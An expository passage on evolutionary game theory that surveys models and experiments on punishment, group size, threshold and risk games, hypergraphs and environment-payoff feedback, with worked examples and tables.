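Suppose everyone in a population playing game A cooperates and would pay 1 to fine a defector 3. As long as there are no defectors, cooperators who never fine anybody can become more common by drift, like unconditional cooperators among tit-for-tat players. Let s be the share of players who still fine. A defector who appears in this population earns 5 − 3s on average and everyone else earns 3, so defectors spread once s falls below two thirds. In game B they earn 3.5 − 3s and spread only when s is below one sixth. Here too, a large temptation gap makes cooperation easier to undermine. Once defectors are present, the players who fine them earn less than the cooperators who do not, so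 selection lowers s when fines are needed to stop defectors from spreading.

*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) compares three kinds of conditional cooperator, each competing with players who always cooperate and players who always defect. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1:

- Players who follow the ordinary strategy of cooperating and punishing lose ground to unconditional cooperators by drift, and the population eventually collapses into defection.
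- Players who reciprocate without punishing end up in a stable mixture with the other two types, whatever the starting point.
- Players who combine this reciprocity with punishment form a stable mixture with a larger share of reciprocators, but only if they start above a threshold.

Adding punishment to the reciprocators' strategy raised the level of cooperation the population could sustain, but it also created a tipping point. This pattern is expected when punishers lose the most payoff while defectors are common.

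An authority with compulsory fees does not have this problem, because everyone who takes part must pay for enforcement. But the fees have to cover the enforcement apparatus even when nobody defects, as Sasaki and his colleagues note.

### Sanctions on networks

In a well-mixed population, a rare punisher lowers its own payoff by fining defectors, but the fines hardly affect the defectors it competes with because each of them rarely meets it. On a network, a punisher competes with the same neighbours it fines. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, calculated how much difference this makes.

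The model places players on a very large network, where each has k neighbours and selection is weak. Each player organises a public goods game with its neighbours and joins the games they organise. A cooperator contributes c to each game, and the total is multiplied by r and shared equally among the group. Punishers also contribute c, and pay α for each defector in the group. A defector pays a fine β for each punisher in the group. Players update their strategies by pairwise comparison.

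Under this rule, the network has no effect on the game without punishment. Cooperators win only if r exceeds k + 1, as in a well-mixed population, so any difference is due to the sanctions. When only punishers and defectors are present, there is a tipping point between them. For k = 4, r = 3, c = 1 and α = 0.7, the formulas of Wang, Perc and Szolnoki give these shares of punishers needed to defeat defectors:

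| Fine β | Well-mixed population | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89% | Defectors always win |
| 0.7 | 57% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 21% |
| 5 | 14% | Punishers always win |

Mild punishment therefore does worse on the network, and strong punishment does better. The network moves the tipping point away from one half, as it does in an ordinary stag hunt when players copy by pairwise comparison. A strong enough fine moves the tipping point all the way to zero, which no fine can do in a well-mixed population. The threshold for this is

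β* = [(k + 1)/3] × [c − rc/(k + 1) + kα] − α

which is about 4.6 in the example. Above it, defectors disappear from any starting point, even when ordinary cooperators are present. Ordinary cooperators and punishers then earn the same, since there is nobody left to punish.

In pool punishment, punishers pay a fixed amount into a fund in advance, and defectors pay a fine if the group contains at least one punisher. Ordinary cooperators always earn more than these punishers, who pay into the fund even when everyone cooperates. In a well-mixed population, the result is full defection. On the network, a fine above about 2.8 in the same example instead produces an endless cycle in which punishers replace defectors, ordinary cooperators replace punishers, and defectors replace ordinary cooperators.

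The calculations assume weak selection, but simulations with stronger selection give a broadly similar picture. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, placed cooperators, defectors and punishers on a square lattice, where each played in groups of five. Defectors spread almost everywhere at first, leaving a few islands of cooperators and punishers. Inside an island, these two types earned the same and copied each other at random, so each small island soon contained only one type. The ordinary cooperators, who were second-order free-riders on the punishers, then had to face defectors without them and lost. When punishing cost 0.1, defectors disappeared too once the fine exceeded about 0.33.

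The "not too hard" in the title refers to a different kind of punisher, one who defects but still fines other defectors. These players helped cooperators when the fine was moderate. With heavy fines, they harmed each other so much that they died out, and the lattice returned to the state it would have had without punishment.

Fining more distant defectors can also help. Wen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect punishment can outperform direct punishment in promoting cooperation in structured populations*, compared fining defectors among a player's eight neighbours (direct punishment) with fining defectors among the sixteen neighbours of those neighbours (indirect punishment). In a prisoner's dilemma where both gaps were a fifth of R − P and each fine cost the punisher 0.03, indirect punishment established cooperation with a fine of 0.1, while direct punishment needed 0.12. But as the indirect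 fine grew, second-order free-riders replaced the punishers, and eliminating defection took a fine of 0.66, compared with 0.26 for direct punishment. Indirect punishment has an advantage only in a narrow range where both the cost and the fine are low.

### Combining peers and institutions

In real societies, both neighbours and courts punish. Nguyen and colleagues simulated both kinds of punishment on a square lattice of 10,000 players with four neighbours each. The game was a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 5, S = 0 and P = 1, so it was temptation-driven. Players used one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, cooperate and punish defectors, or cooperate and reward everyone who cooperated with them. An institution could then reward or fine any of these types by 1, so the researchers could examine which types it should support.

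Rewarding ordinary cooperators did not increase cooperation, and sometimes reduced it. Rewarding punishers, or punishers and rewarders together, increased cooperation most. Institutional fines increased cooperation only when defectors were among those fined. Fining punishers, as a state might do with vigilantes, brought cooperation close to zero because it removed the players who had limited defection.

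Defectors survived under every policy, and the policies often had modest effects. When each act of punishing or rewarding lowered a player's own payoff by 0.6 and changed the other player's by 3, the share of cooperators fell to less than a third of its initial value even under the best institutional fine. The fine of 1 was small for this game because it lowers the temptation gap only from 2 to 1 and the punishment gap from 1 to 0.

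The ranking of policies needs some caution. Adding the same amount to everyone's payoff does not change who copies whom, so rewarding only ordinary cooperators by 1 should have the same effect on cooperation as fining each of the other three types by 1. But Nguyen and colleagues report that the fines clearly increased cooperation and the reward did not. One of the two sets of simulations probably does not match the equations.

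The policies that produced the most cooperation did not produce the most welfare, which Nguyen and colleagues measure as total payoffs minus the institution's spending. Punishers were best at limiting defection, but each act of punishment lowers the payoffs of both the punisher and the punished. Rewarders created value whenever the reward exceeded its cost.

### What punishment does in experiments

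For more than twenty years, experiments have produced conflicting results on how punishment affects welfare. In a typical study, a group plays a public goods game, and after each round members can pay to reduce one another's earnings. This usually raises contributions, but the cost of the punishment can exceed the gain. Most studies change only one or two features of the game, so it is hard to know why their results differ.

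Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game at once. Groups had between 2 and 20 members and played between 1 and 30 rounds. Some could chat, some could see one another's earnings, and some could give rewards. The return on contributions and the cost and severity of punishment also varied. For every combination, they compared groups that could punish with groups that could not. They recruited 7,100 people online, who made 147,618 decisions under 360 conditions. They first ran 320 conditions once each to look for patterns, then tested their predictions on 40 new conditions with 8 to 12 repetitions of each.

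Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what people could give in the first wave, and from 74 to 82 per cent in the second. Welfare was measured on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. With punishment, average welfare fell from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop could be due to chance.

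The effect of punishment varied widely between settings. In the second wave, punishment lowered welfare from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. A statistical model fitted to the first wave explained about half of the variation in how well groups with punishment did in the second. The researchers also asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to make the same predictions. None of them predicted better than the model, and the academics did no better than the public.

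Communication mattered most. Scrambling the information on whether groups could chat raised the model's prediction error by 60 per cent, more than three times the increase for any other feature. Punishment worked better in groups that could talk, perhaps because they could agree on what to punish and avoid retaliation. Longer games made punishment more effective only when people could communicate. The option to reward also helped consistently.

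The size of the fine relative to its cost made almost no difference to the predictions. This is puzzling because in the theoretical models that ratio determines where the tipping point lies. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the context may matter more than the mechanics of punishment, or that their own model may have fitted chance patterns in the first wave. It is also possible that most groups were never near a tipping point. They contributed almost three quarters of their money even without punishment, so few of them were stuck at low contributions.

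Another set of experiments suggests that severity matters more when cooperation is unlikely. In *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly*, Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki (2013) compared severe and mild punishment, at the same cost to the punisher, among people playing snowdrift games. Severe punishment was clearly better only under very adverse conditions, when people would hardly have cooperated without sanctions. Some cooperation survives in a snowdrift game without any sanctions, so a heavy fine has less room to increase it.

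## Groups of more than two players

In a pair, the partner either cooperates or defects, so two payoff gaps describe all of a player's incentives. In a group of five, from zero to four of the others may cooperate, and cooperating may yield a higher payoff than defecting at some of these numbers but not at others.

### From two gaps to a curve

The standard model of group cooperation is the public goods game, which Sasaki and others used to study fines and rewards. Each cooperator pays a cost c to create a benefit b, which all n members of the group share equally, including defectors. Suppose five people play with c = 1 and b = 4. Each contributor gets back 0.8 from their own contribution, so they lose 0.2 by contributing, whatever the others do. But everyone earns 3 if all contribute and nothing if nobody does. The public goods game extends the donation game to groups, with a net cost of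 c − b/n for each cooperator.

In other group games, the gain from cooperating depends on how many partners cooperate. Let gain(j) be what a player with j cooperating partners earns by cooperating, minus what the same player would earn by defecting. With two players, gain(0) is −F and gain(1) is −G. A group of n has n such numbers, which form a curve. In a well-mixed population the number of cooperating partners varies by chance, and the advantage of cooperating is the average gain:

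advantage = Σⱼ C(n − 1, j) xʲ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ʲ gain(j), summed over j from 0 to n − 1

Here C(n − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j partners out of n − 1.

The two ends of the curve still determine whether a rare type can spread. A few cooperators spread among defectors if gain(0) is positive, and a few defectors spread among cooperators if gain(n − 1) is negative. Between the ends, the advantage crosses zero at most as many times as the gains change sign, and if it crosses fewer times, the difference is even. A pair has only two gains, so the advantage crosses zero at most once, at either a tipping point or a stable mixture, while larger groups can have both.

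### Rising and falling returns

Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, let the value of each contribution depend on how many others contribute. The first cooperator creates a benefit b, the second adds wb, the third w²b, and so on. If w is below 1, the benefits are discounted. Foraging yeast cells, for example, secrete an enzyme that turns their surroundings into food. The first cells to secrete it may save the group from starvation, but extra food is worth less and less. If w is above 1, there is synergy, as when doubling the amount of enzyme more than doubles the speed of a reaction.

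Stark's extended donation game uses the same factor, but there a cooperator gets nothing from its own contribution. In the public goods game it gets a share, so

gain(j) = (b/n)wʲ − c

advantage = (b/n)(1 − x + wx)ⁿ⁻¹ − c

These are the gains in three groups of five, with c = 1:

| Cooperating partners | Constant returns (b = 4, w = 1) | Falling returns (b = 6, w = 0.8) | Rising returns (b = 4, w = 1.2) |
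|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.15 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.39 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −0.20 | −0.51 | 0.66 |
| Outcome | No cooperators | Stable mixture, 22% cooperators | Tipping point at 29% |

The gains change sign at most once when w is constant, so the two-player sign rule carries over. Falling returns make a game temptation-driven and rising returns make it punishment-driven. The interior rest point, if there is one, is

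x* = [1 − (cn/b)^(1/(n − 1))]/(1 − w)

Hauert (2005) adds in *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* that everyone in the stable mixture still earns less than they would under full cooperation, as in the two-player snowdrift game.

Group size matters because each contribution's benefit is split among more people in a larger group. If b and w stay the same and only the number of members changes, the outcomes are:

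| Group size | Falling returns (b = 6, w = 0.8) | Rising returns (b = 4, w = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Everyone cooperates | Everyone cooperates |
| 4 | Stable mixture, 63% cooperators | Everyone cooperates |
| 5 | Stable mixture, 22% cooperators | Tipping point at 29% |
| 6 | No cooperators | Tipping point at 42% |
| 10 | No cooperators | Tipping point at 54% |
| 20 | No cooperators | Tipping point at 44% |

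With rising returns, the tipping point falls again in large groups. Hauert and colleagues write that synergy makes smaller groups bistable and leaves larger ones in defection. Their condition for bistability, wⁿ⁻¹ > cn/b > 1, implies the reverse, because wⁿ⁻¹ eventually outgrows any multiple of n. The fall in the tipping point is an artefact of letting synergy grow without limit. In the group of 20, the last contributor would create a benefit of 128, compared with 4 for the first.

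### A tipping point and a mixture in one game

Many joint tasks need a minimum number of contributors, after which more help makes no difference. Suppose five players each receive 10 if at least three contribute, and a contribution costs 2. Contributing changes the result only if exactly two of the other four contribute. The gains for zero to four cooperating partners are therefore −2, −2, 8, −2 and −2. The probability that exactly two of the four partners cooperate is 6x²(1 − x)², so

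advantage = 60x²(1 − x)² − 2

Contributing and defecting give equal payoffs when about 24 or 76 per cent of the population contributes. Below 24 per cent, most groups fail even with one more contributor, so cooperation dies out. Between 24 and 76 per cent, a player's contribution is decisive often enough that contributing gives a higher payoff than defecting, so cooperation spreads. Above 76 per cent, most groups already have enough contributors, so defection spreads. A population that starts above 24 per cent therefore settles at 76 per cent.

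At the ends of the curve, a lone contributor loses 2 and a lone defector gains 2, as in a donation game with a cost of 2, where cooperators always die out. Between the ends, however, the gain from contributing first rises, as in a stag hunt, and then falls, as in a snowdrift game, so bistability and partial cooperation occur together.

At the stable mixture, 91 per cent of groups reach the threshold and players earn 7.5 on average. They would earn 8 if everyone contributed, and 8.8 if exactly three members of each group contributed.

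Changing the number of contributors required, with the same benefit and cost, moves the game from a pure snowdrift pattern to a pure stag hunt pattern:

| Contributors required | Tipping point | Stable state above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 33% cooperators |
| 2 | 6% | 55% cooperators |
| 3 | 24% | 76% cooperators |
| 4 | 45% | 94% cooperators |
| 5 | 67% | Everyone cooperates |

A stricter requirement makes cooperation harder to start but raises the level it reaches.

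### Hunting and shovelling in groups

Lionesses in Etosha National Park in Namibia hunt together, with two driving the prey towards one or two others lying in wait. The method fails with two lionesses, works with three and works better with four. Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009) model this in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* as a public goods game in which contributions are multiplied and shared equally, but only if at least M members contribute. Unlike in the five-player game above, contributions beyond M still add to the pot.

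If the multiplier exceeds the group size n, each contribution beyond the threshold returns more to the contributor than they put in, and a tipping point separates full defection from full cooperation. If the multiplier is somewhat below n, there is still a tipping point, but the population above it settles into a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. As the multiplier falls further, these two rest points approach each other, and at a critical value they meet at x = M/n. Below that value, defectors always win.

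The smallest example is a boat with three people, at least two of whom must row. The critical multiplier is 2.25. With a multiplier of 2.5, the tipping point is at 46 per cent cooperators and the stable mixture has 88 per cent. With 3.5, the tipping point is at 27 per cent, and populations that start above it end up fully cooperating. Without the requirement for two rowers, a multiplier of 2.5 would lead to full defection, because each contributor would get back only 2.5/3 of what they put in. Under the requirement, a lone rower produces nothing, but the second rower's contribution counts double because the first rower's contribution then takes effect too.

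In *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games* (Souza, Pacheco and Santos, 2009), contributors share the work of producing a fixed benefit. If drivers meet at a crossroads blocked by snow, each gets a benefit b once the road is clear, and each of the k drivers who shovel bears a cost of c/k. When one person can do the whole job, the population always settles at a mixture of cooperators and defectors, and the share of cooperators falls as groups grow. If b is five times c, the share is 89 per cent in pairs, 46 per cent in groups of five, 25 per cent in groups of ten and 13 per cent in groups of 20. The average number of shovellers rises only from 2.3 in groups of five to 2.6 in groups of 20, so the extra members of larger groups mostly wait for others to shovel.

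If the job needs at least M shovellers, with M between 1 and n, and each one in a smaller team wastes an effort of c/M, a tipping point appears below the stable mixture. Souza and colleagues prove that each group size and threshold has a critical ratio of c to b. Below this ratio there are always two interior rest points, the lower unstable and the upper stable, and above it cooperation disappears. When M is a large part of the group, cooperation can survive even if c is larger than b, because the contributors share c.

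In both models, cooperators are at a disadvantage if the group is nearly as large as the population. This is the disadvantage they also face in very small populations, which biologists call spite. If the group includes the whole population, everyone shares the same pot, so contributors always earn less than defectors. Pacheco and colleagues give an example with no threshold, groups of ten and a multiplier of 12. Cooperators win in large populations, neither type has an advantage in a population of 55, and defectors win in smaller ones. If the groups also need at least five contributors, a population of 20 has both a tipping point and a mixture, while a large population has only a tipping point. Population size can therefore change the kind of dilemma as well as how much chance affects the outcome.

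### Cooperating to avert a loss

Some groups cooperate to avoid losing what they already have. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*, had climate agreements in mind. Each member of a group of n starts with an endowment b, and cooperators contribute a fraction c of it. If fewer than M members contribute, everyone in the group loses what they have left with a probability called the risk. Let p(x) be the probability that exactly M − 1 of the other members contribute. Then

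advantage = b × [risk × p(x) − c]

With five players, a threshold of three, an endowment of 10, a contribution of 20 per cent and a certain loss, this is the threshold game worked through above. As the risk falls, contributing protects less, and the tipping point and the mixture move towards each other:

| Risk of losing everything if the group fails | Tipping point | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
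| 100% | 24% | 76% |
| 80% | 29% | 71% |
| 60% | 38% | 62% |
| Below 53% | None | No cooperators |

In general, cooperation can persist only if c divided by the risk is less than the maximum of p(x), which occurs at x = (M − 1)/(n − 1).

That condition explains why large groups do worse. Suppose a bare majority must contribute, the contribution is again 20 per cent and the loss is certain. In a group of 15, a player's chance of being decisive is at most 21 per cent, just enough to justify contributing. In a group of 17 it is at most 19.6 per cent, so cooperation is impossible. Santos and Pacheco also found that cooperation was highest in small groups when the threshold stayed at two contributors. They conclude that many regional agreements may work better than world summits.

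The conclusion assumes that each group can avert its own loss. This holds for a regional agreement on flood defences, but less well for one on greenhouse gases, because emissions elsewhere can still cause the loss. The model's payoffs also do not match its rules. Under the rules, members lose only what they have left, so contributing to a group that is certain to lose everything should not lower a member's payoff. The payoff formula still subtracts the full contribution, which makes cooperation look harder to start than the rules imply.

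Random changes of strategy can help a population start cooperating. In simulations with 50 players, each group of six needed three contributors, contributing cost 10 per cent of the endowment, and players occasionally switched strategy at random. When the risk was high, cooperators were usually in the majority, whatever the starting point. The formula gives a tipping point of about 12 per cent cooperators in this case, so a few random switches to cooperation can get the population past it.

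Uneven group sizes also helped cooperation. Santos and Pacheco built a scale-free network of 500 players in which each player and its neighbours formed a group, with an average of seven members. When every group needed three contributors and the risk was high, the stable share of cooperators was higher than in a well-mixed population and the tipping point was slightly lower. Large groups around hubs reach a fixed threshold easily, so cooperating hubs get high payoffs and their neighbours in smaller groups copy them. The benefit was smaller when the threshold grew with group size.

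All these results treat the risk as constant, but *Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (2024) argues that people's perception of risk should change as countries adopt and carry out their policies.

### Mixing different kinds of group

If some groups have rising returns and others have falling returns, the gain curve can bend in the opposite direction from a threshold game's. *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that players cannot know in advance which kind of group they are joining, just as a basketball team cannot know whether an extra star will improve it.

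In one of their examples, groups have five members, a contribution costs 1, and the first contribution creates a benefit of 5.1. Each group has a 40 per cent chance of synergy (w = 1.15) and a 60 per cent chance of discounting (w = 0.85). The average gains from contributing with zero to four cooperating partners are 0.020, −0.011, −0.018, −0.004 and 0.033. Because the gains change from positive to negative and back to positive, the stable mixture, at 22 per cent cooperators, lies below the tipping point, at 69 per cent. A population that starts below 69 per cent settles at 22 per cent, and one that starts above it reaches full cooperation. Discounting outweighs synergy when there are few cooperators, but it can reduce the value of a further contribution only to zero, while synergy keeps increasing it.

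In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) found the same combination when people played both in pairs and in groups of three, with returns falling in one and rising in the other. If returns rise in both kinds of group, or fall in both, mixing them only shifts the thresholds. When all groups are the same size, raising the benefit makes cooperation grow gradually if returns fall and jump from none to full if returns rise, as in games A and B when their gaps gradually shrink.

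### Networks of groups

A hypergraph is a network whose links can join three or more players in a single game, as well as pairs. In *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 players on random hypergraphs with both two-player and three-player games.

Their two-player game was a prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, so both gaps were 0.5. The three-player game also gave a cooperator 0.5 less than a defector if the other two players both cooperated or both defected. But if one of them cooperated and the other defected, cooperating paid more, by 2.5 in the main example. The three gains were thus −0.5, 2.5 and −0.5, the same pattern as in the boat that needs two rowers. If s is the share of games with three players, the advantage of cooperating in a well-mixed population is

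advantage = 6sx(1 − x) − 0.5

When s is below one third, this is negative at every share of cooperators, and cooperation dies out. Just above one third, a tipping point appears slightly below 50 per cent cooperators and a stable mixture slightly above it. A population that starts above the tipping point can then settle at about half cooperators, whereas a slightly smaller s would have left none. Civilini and colleagues call this sudden change "explosive". When half the games have three players, the tipping point is at 21 per cent and the mixture at 79 per cent.

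The simulations agreed closely with the well-mixed formula, so the bistability came from the payoffs of the three-player games, not from the network's structure. It also requires a large enough gain from cooperating over defecting when one of the other two players cooperates and the other defects. If that gain were only 0.5, even a population that played only three-player games could not sustain cooperation.

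Other studies find that network structure matters more. Hauert (2006) simulated synergy and discounting on ordinary networks and found that, much as in two-player games, fixed neighbours helped cooperators in bistable games but not always in games like snowdrift. Zhu and colleagues found that a regular network hindered cooperation when synergistic groups were rare and favoured it when they were common. Llabrés and colleagues report that scale-free hypergraphs promote cooperation, though the effect depends partly on where the first cooperators are.

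Players may also behave differently in pairs than in larger groups. *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher‐order networks* (2025) reports simulations of this. When the two behaviours did not influence each other and the three-player dilemma was mild, players ended up defecting in every pair and cooperating in every larger group. When the behaviours did influence each other and the three-player dilemma was very mild, everyone cooperated in both. A severe three-player dilemma led to full defection whether or not the behaviours influenced each other.

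### When defection changes the game

Chen, Wu and Guan (2025), in *Higher-order evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, built on Civilini and colleagues' hypergraphs by letting defection make the game worse. A pair or group of three plays a good version of its game while it has at least two cooperators. With fewer, it switches to a worse version, in which defectors gain less from exploiting each cooperator.

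Without this switch, the two-player game is a donation game with cost c. If the switch reduces the exploiter's payoff by e, the temptation gap falls from c to c − e and the punishment gap remains c. The game becomes a stag hunt when e exceeds c, and cooperation takes over only if the fraction of cooperators is above the tipping point c/e, which is one quarter when c = 0.1 and e = 0.4. A fine imposed only on those who defect against cooperators would change the gaps in the same way.

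In groups of three, a single defector does not damage the game, because two cooperators remain. The gain from cooperating is −c when neither or both partners cooperate, and a value that increases with e when only one does. If that value is 0.6, with c and e as before, the tipping point is at 8 per cent cooperators and the stable mixture has 92 per cent. Cooperation therefore starts more easily in groups of three than in pairs, but a few defectors can persist, whereas in pairs they would disappear.

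That advantage depends on a large middle gain. With e = 0.2 and a three-player game in which the middle gain is zero, pairs have a tipping point at 50 per cent, while groups of three always end in full defection. Adding three-player games can then destroy cooperation that pairs alone would have sustained.

In simulations with 5,000 players, the results mostly matched the formula. The main exception was when e was 0.8 and most games had three players. The formula predicts a tipping point of about 5 per cent in that case, but cooperation was the only stable outcome in the simulations. Chen, Wu and Guan attribute the difference to clusters of cooperators and to random copying, which the replicator equation leaves out.

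## Payoffs that change with the level of cooperation

Fishers who take too much deplete the stock, and once the stock is low, heavy fishing may no longer be profitable. A population's behavior can therefore change the payoffs of the game it plays.

### The oscillating tragedy of the commons

In the tragedy of the commons, herders overgraze a shared pasture because each gains from adding animals while all bear the damage. *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback* (Weitz, Eksin and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens if the damage changes the herders' incentives.

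In this model, a number n measures the state of the environment, from 0 (depleted) to 1 (rich). In the rich state, players face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In the depleted state, cooperators and defectors swap payoffs: a cooperator gets T from a cooperator and P from a defector, while a defector gets R from a cooperator and S from a defector. Between these states, the payoffs are an average of the two tables, with weight n on the ordinary one. The gaps G and F are therefore multiplied by 2n − 1, so they are zero at n = 1/2 and become −G and −F in the depleted state.

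Cooperators restore the environment θ times as fast as defectors damage it:

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

The environment improves when the share of cooperators x is above 1/(1 + θ). If it starts out depleted, with few cooperators, cooperation has the higher payoff, so it spreads and the environment recovers. Once the state of the environment, n, passes one half, defection has the higher payoff, so defectors take over and deplete the environment until cooperation has the higher payoff again. With R = 3, S = 0, T = 5, P = 1 and θ = 2, there is a rest point at one third cooperators and n = 1/2, but a population that starts anywhere else circles it indefinitely.

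These closed loops depend on the exact swap of payoffs. Weitz and colleagues also let the depleted state have any negative gaps G₀ and F₀, and the rich state any positive gaps G₁ and F₁. The swings then grow if

F₁/G₁ > F₀/G₀

and die down if the inequality is reversed. Growing swings bring the population ever closer to the extremes, where it stays longer each time before moving on.

The condition becomes clearer when we look at the game played at the rest point. The swings die down if that game is a snowdrift game and grow if it is a stag hunt, as in two examples by Weitz and colleagues with θ = 2:

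| Gaps in the rich state | Gaps in the depleted state | Gaps at the rest point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = 0.5, F = 0.25 | G = −1.5, F = −0.25 | G = −0.17, F = 0.08 (stag hunt) | Growing swings |
| G = 3, F = 1 | G = −1.5, F = −0.95 | G = 0.32, F = −0.16 (snowdrift) | Settles at one third cooperators |

The environment responds gradually, so a small rise in cooperation barely changes it at first. The rise then grows in a stag hunt and fades in a snowdrift game, as it would with fixed payoffs.

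If depletion changes both gaps to the same negative value, say −0.5, the condition for growing swings is F₁ > G₁. Game A then settles at a mixture, while the swings in game B keep growing. But the larger gap in the rich state does not always determine the outcome. The first game in the table is temptation-driven when the environment is rich, yet it cycles because the temptation gap dominates even more when the environment is depleted.

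How fast the environment changes makes no difference to these outcomes. They depend more on whether a lone cooperator gains in the depleted state. If the game there is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, the population ends up with no cooperators and a ruined environment. A snowdrift game can prevent this, but only if it supports enough cooperation. In one example, the environment holds steady when 83 per cent of the population cooperates, so a depleted-state game that supports only 75 per cent cooperators has too few to start a recovery. If a higher payoff for cooperating with defectors raises that share to 89 per cent, the environment partly recovers and cooperation falls back to 83 per cent.

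In a version with local interactions, Lin and Weitz (2019) found that waves of cooperators can travel through the population.

### When the payoffs respond at once

The model in which a lone cooperator among defectors earns P, mentioned when the four payoffs were introduced, uses the same swap. In it, Chen and colleagues replace the environment n with the current share of cooperators x. Full cooperation gives the ordinary payoffs, full defection gives the swapped ones, and the payoffs change linearly in between. A single equation then describes the population:

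dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(2x − 1)[xG + (1 − x)F]

This is the replicator equation for fixed payoffs multiplied by 2x − 1. Cooperation therefore moves in the same direction as in the fixed game when x is above one half, and in the opposite direction when x is below one half.

The rest points are 0, 1, 1/2 and the value at which the square bracket is zero:

x* = (P − S)/(P − S + R − T)

This is F/(F − G), the interior rest point of the fixed game. The stability of each follows from the gaps:

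- Full defection is stable if F is negative, because a few cooperators now multiply at the rate F instead of −F.
- Full cooperation is stable if G is negative, as usual.
- One half is stable if F + G is positive, which means that defection is risk-dominant in the ordinary game.
- The point x* keeps the stability it has in the fixed game if it lies above one half, and has the opposite stability if it lies below.

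| Game at full cooperation | Stable shares of cooperators | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1/2 | None |
| Snowdrift game | 0, and the larger of 1/2 and x* | The smaller of 1/2 and x* |
| Stag hunt | The smaller of 1/2 and x*, and 1 | The larger of 1/2 and x* |
| Harmony game | 0 and 1 | 1/2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, defection gives the higher payoff when more than half of the players cooperate, and cooperation does when fewer than half do, so games A and B both settle at one half. Both payoff gaps between defecting and cooperating are zero at that level, so a player's payoff depends only on what the partner does. The average payoff is about 2.4 in game A and 1.6 in game B, compared with 3 under full cooperation.

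A stag hunt becomes bistable between partial and full cooperation. In the two-thirds hunt, cooperation still spreads above two thirds and declines below it, as in the fixed game, but the decline stops at one half because the payoffs reverse there. In the quarter hunt, x* lies below one half, so it changes from a tipping point into a stable mixture. A population that starts below one half ends up with 25 per cent cooperators, and one that starts above it reaches full cooperation.

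Two values of T divide the outcomes. At T = R, full cooperation loses its stability. At T = R + S − P, the points 1/2 and x* coincide and exchange stability. With R = 3 and S = 1, these critical values are 3 and 4 when P = 0, and 3 and 2 when P = 2:

| P | T | Game at full cooperation | Stable shares of cooperators | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 3 | Harmony | 0 and 1 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 3 to 4 | Snowdrift | 0 and 1/(T − 2) | 1/2 |
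| 0 | Above 4 | Snowdrift | 0 and 1/2 | 1/(T − 2) |
| 2 | Below 2 | Stag hunt | 1/(4 − T) and 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 to 3 | Stag hunt | 1/2 and 1 | 1/(4 − T) |
| 2 | Above 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | 1/2 | None |

Full defection is stable at every T when P = 0 and at no T when P = 2. Raising P above S helps cooperation start, because a lone cooperator among defectors earns P while the defectors earn S from each other. In a fixed game, it has the opposite effect. Chen and colleagues write that enough punishment delays the loss of cooperative states, but a higher P does not protect full cooperation, which becomes unstable at T = R whatever P is. A higher P also lowers the other critical value of T.

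Chen and colleagues also simulated 10,000 players on a square lattice. The results match the theory only roughly, although the paper reports that they agree. A prisoner's dilemma with P = 2 and T = 4 settled at about 35 per cent cooperators instead of the predicted 50. In the snowdrift game with P = 0 and T = 3.5, even populations that started with many cooperators settled at about 20 per cent, compared with a predicted 67. Both stag hunts they tested reached full cooperation from every starting share of cooperators.

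### How much depends on the reversal

Chen and colleagues swapped the payoffs to avoid adding parameters to the model. As a result, two cooperators earn T in a ruined environment, which in a prisoner's dilemma is more than the R they earn in a healthy one. This changes what people earn and may affect the lattice results, but it does not affect the dynamics of a well-mixed population, which depend only on the payoff gaps.

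The gaps themselves are also an assumption. If they can take any values G₀ and F₀ at full defection and G₁ and F₁ at full cooperation, the advantage of cooperating is

−[(1 − x)²F₀ + x(1 − x)(G₀ + F₁) + x²G₁]

This has the same form as a three-player game with fixed payoffs, in which the gains from cooperating with zero, one and two cooperating partners are −F₀, −(G₀ + F₁)/2 and −G₁. It can therefore cross zero twice. The next table keeps game A or game B at full cooperation and varies the gaps at full defection:

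| Gaps at full defection | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reversal | Stable mixture, 50% cooperators | Stable mixture, 50% |
| Both −0.5 | Stable mixture, 33% | Stable mixture, 23% |
| Both −2 | Stable mixture, 59% | Stable mixture, 67% |
| G₀ = −2, F₀ = 0.25 | Tipping point at 20%, stable mixture at 33% | No cooperators |
| Both 0.25 | No cooperators | No cooperators |

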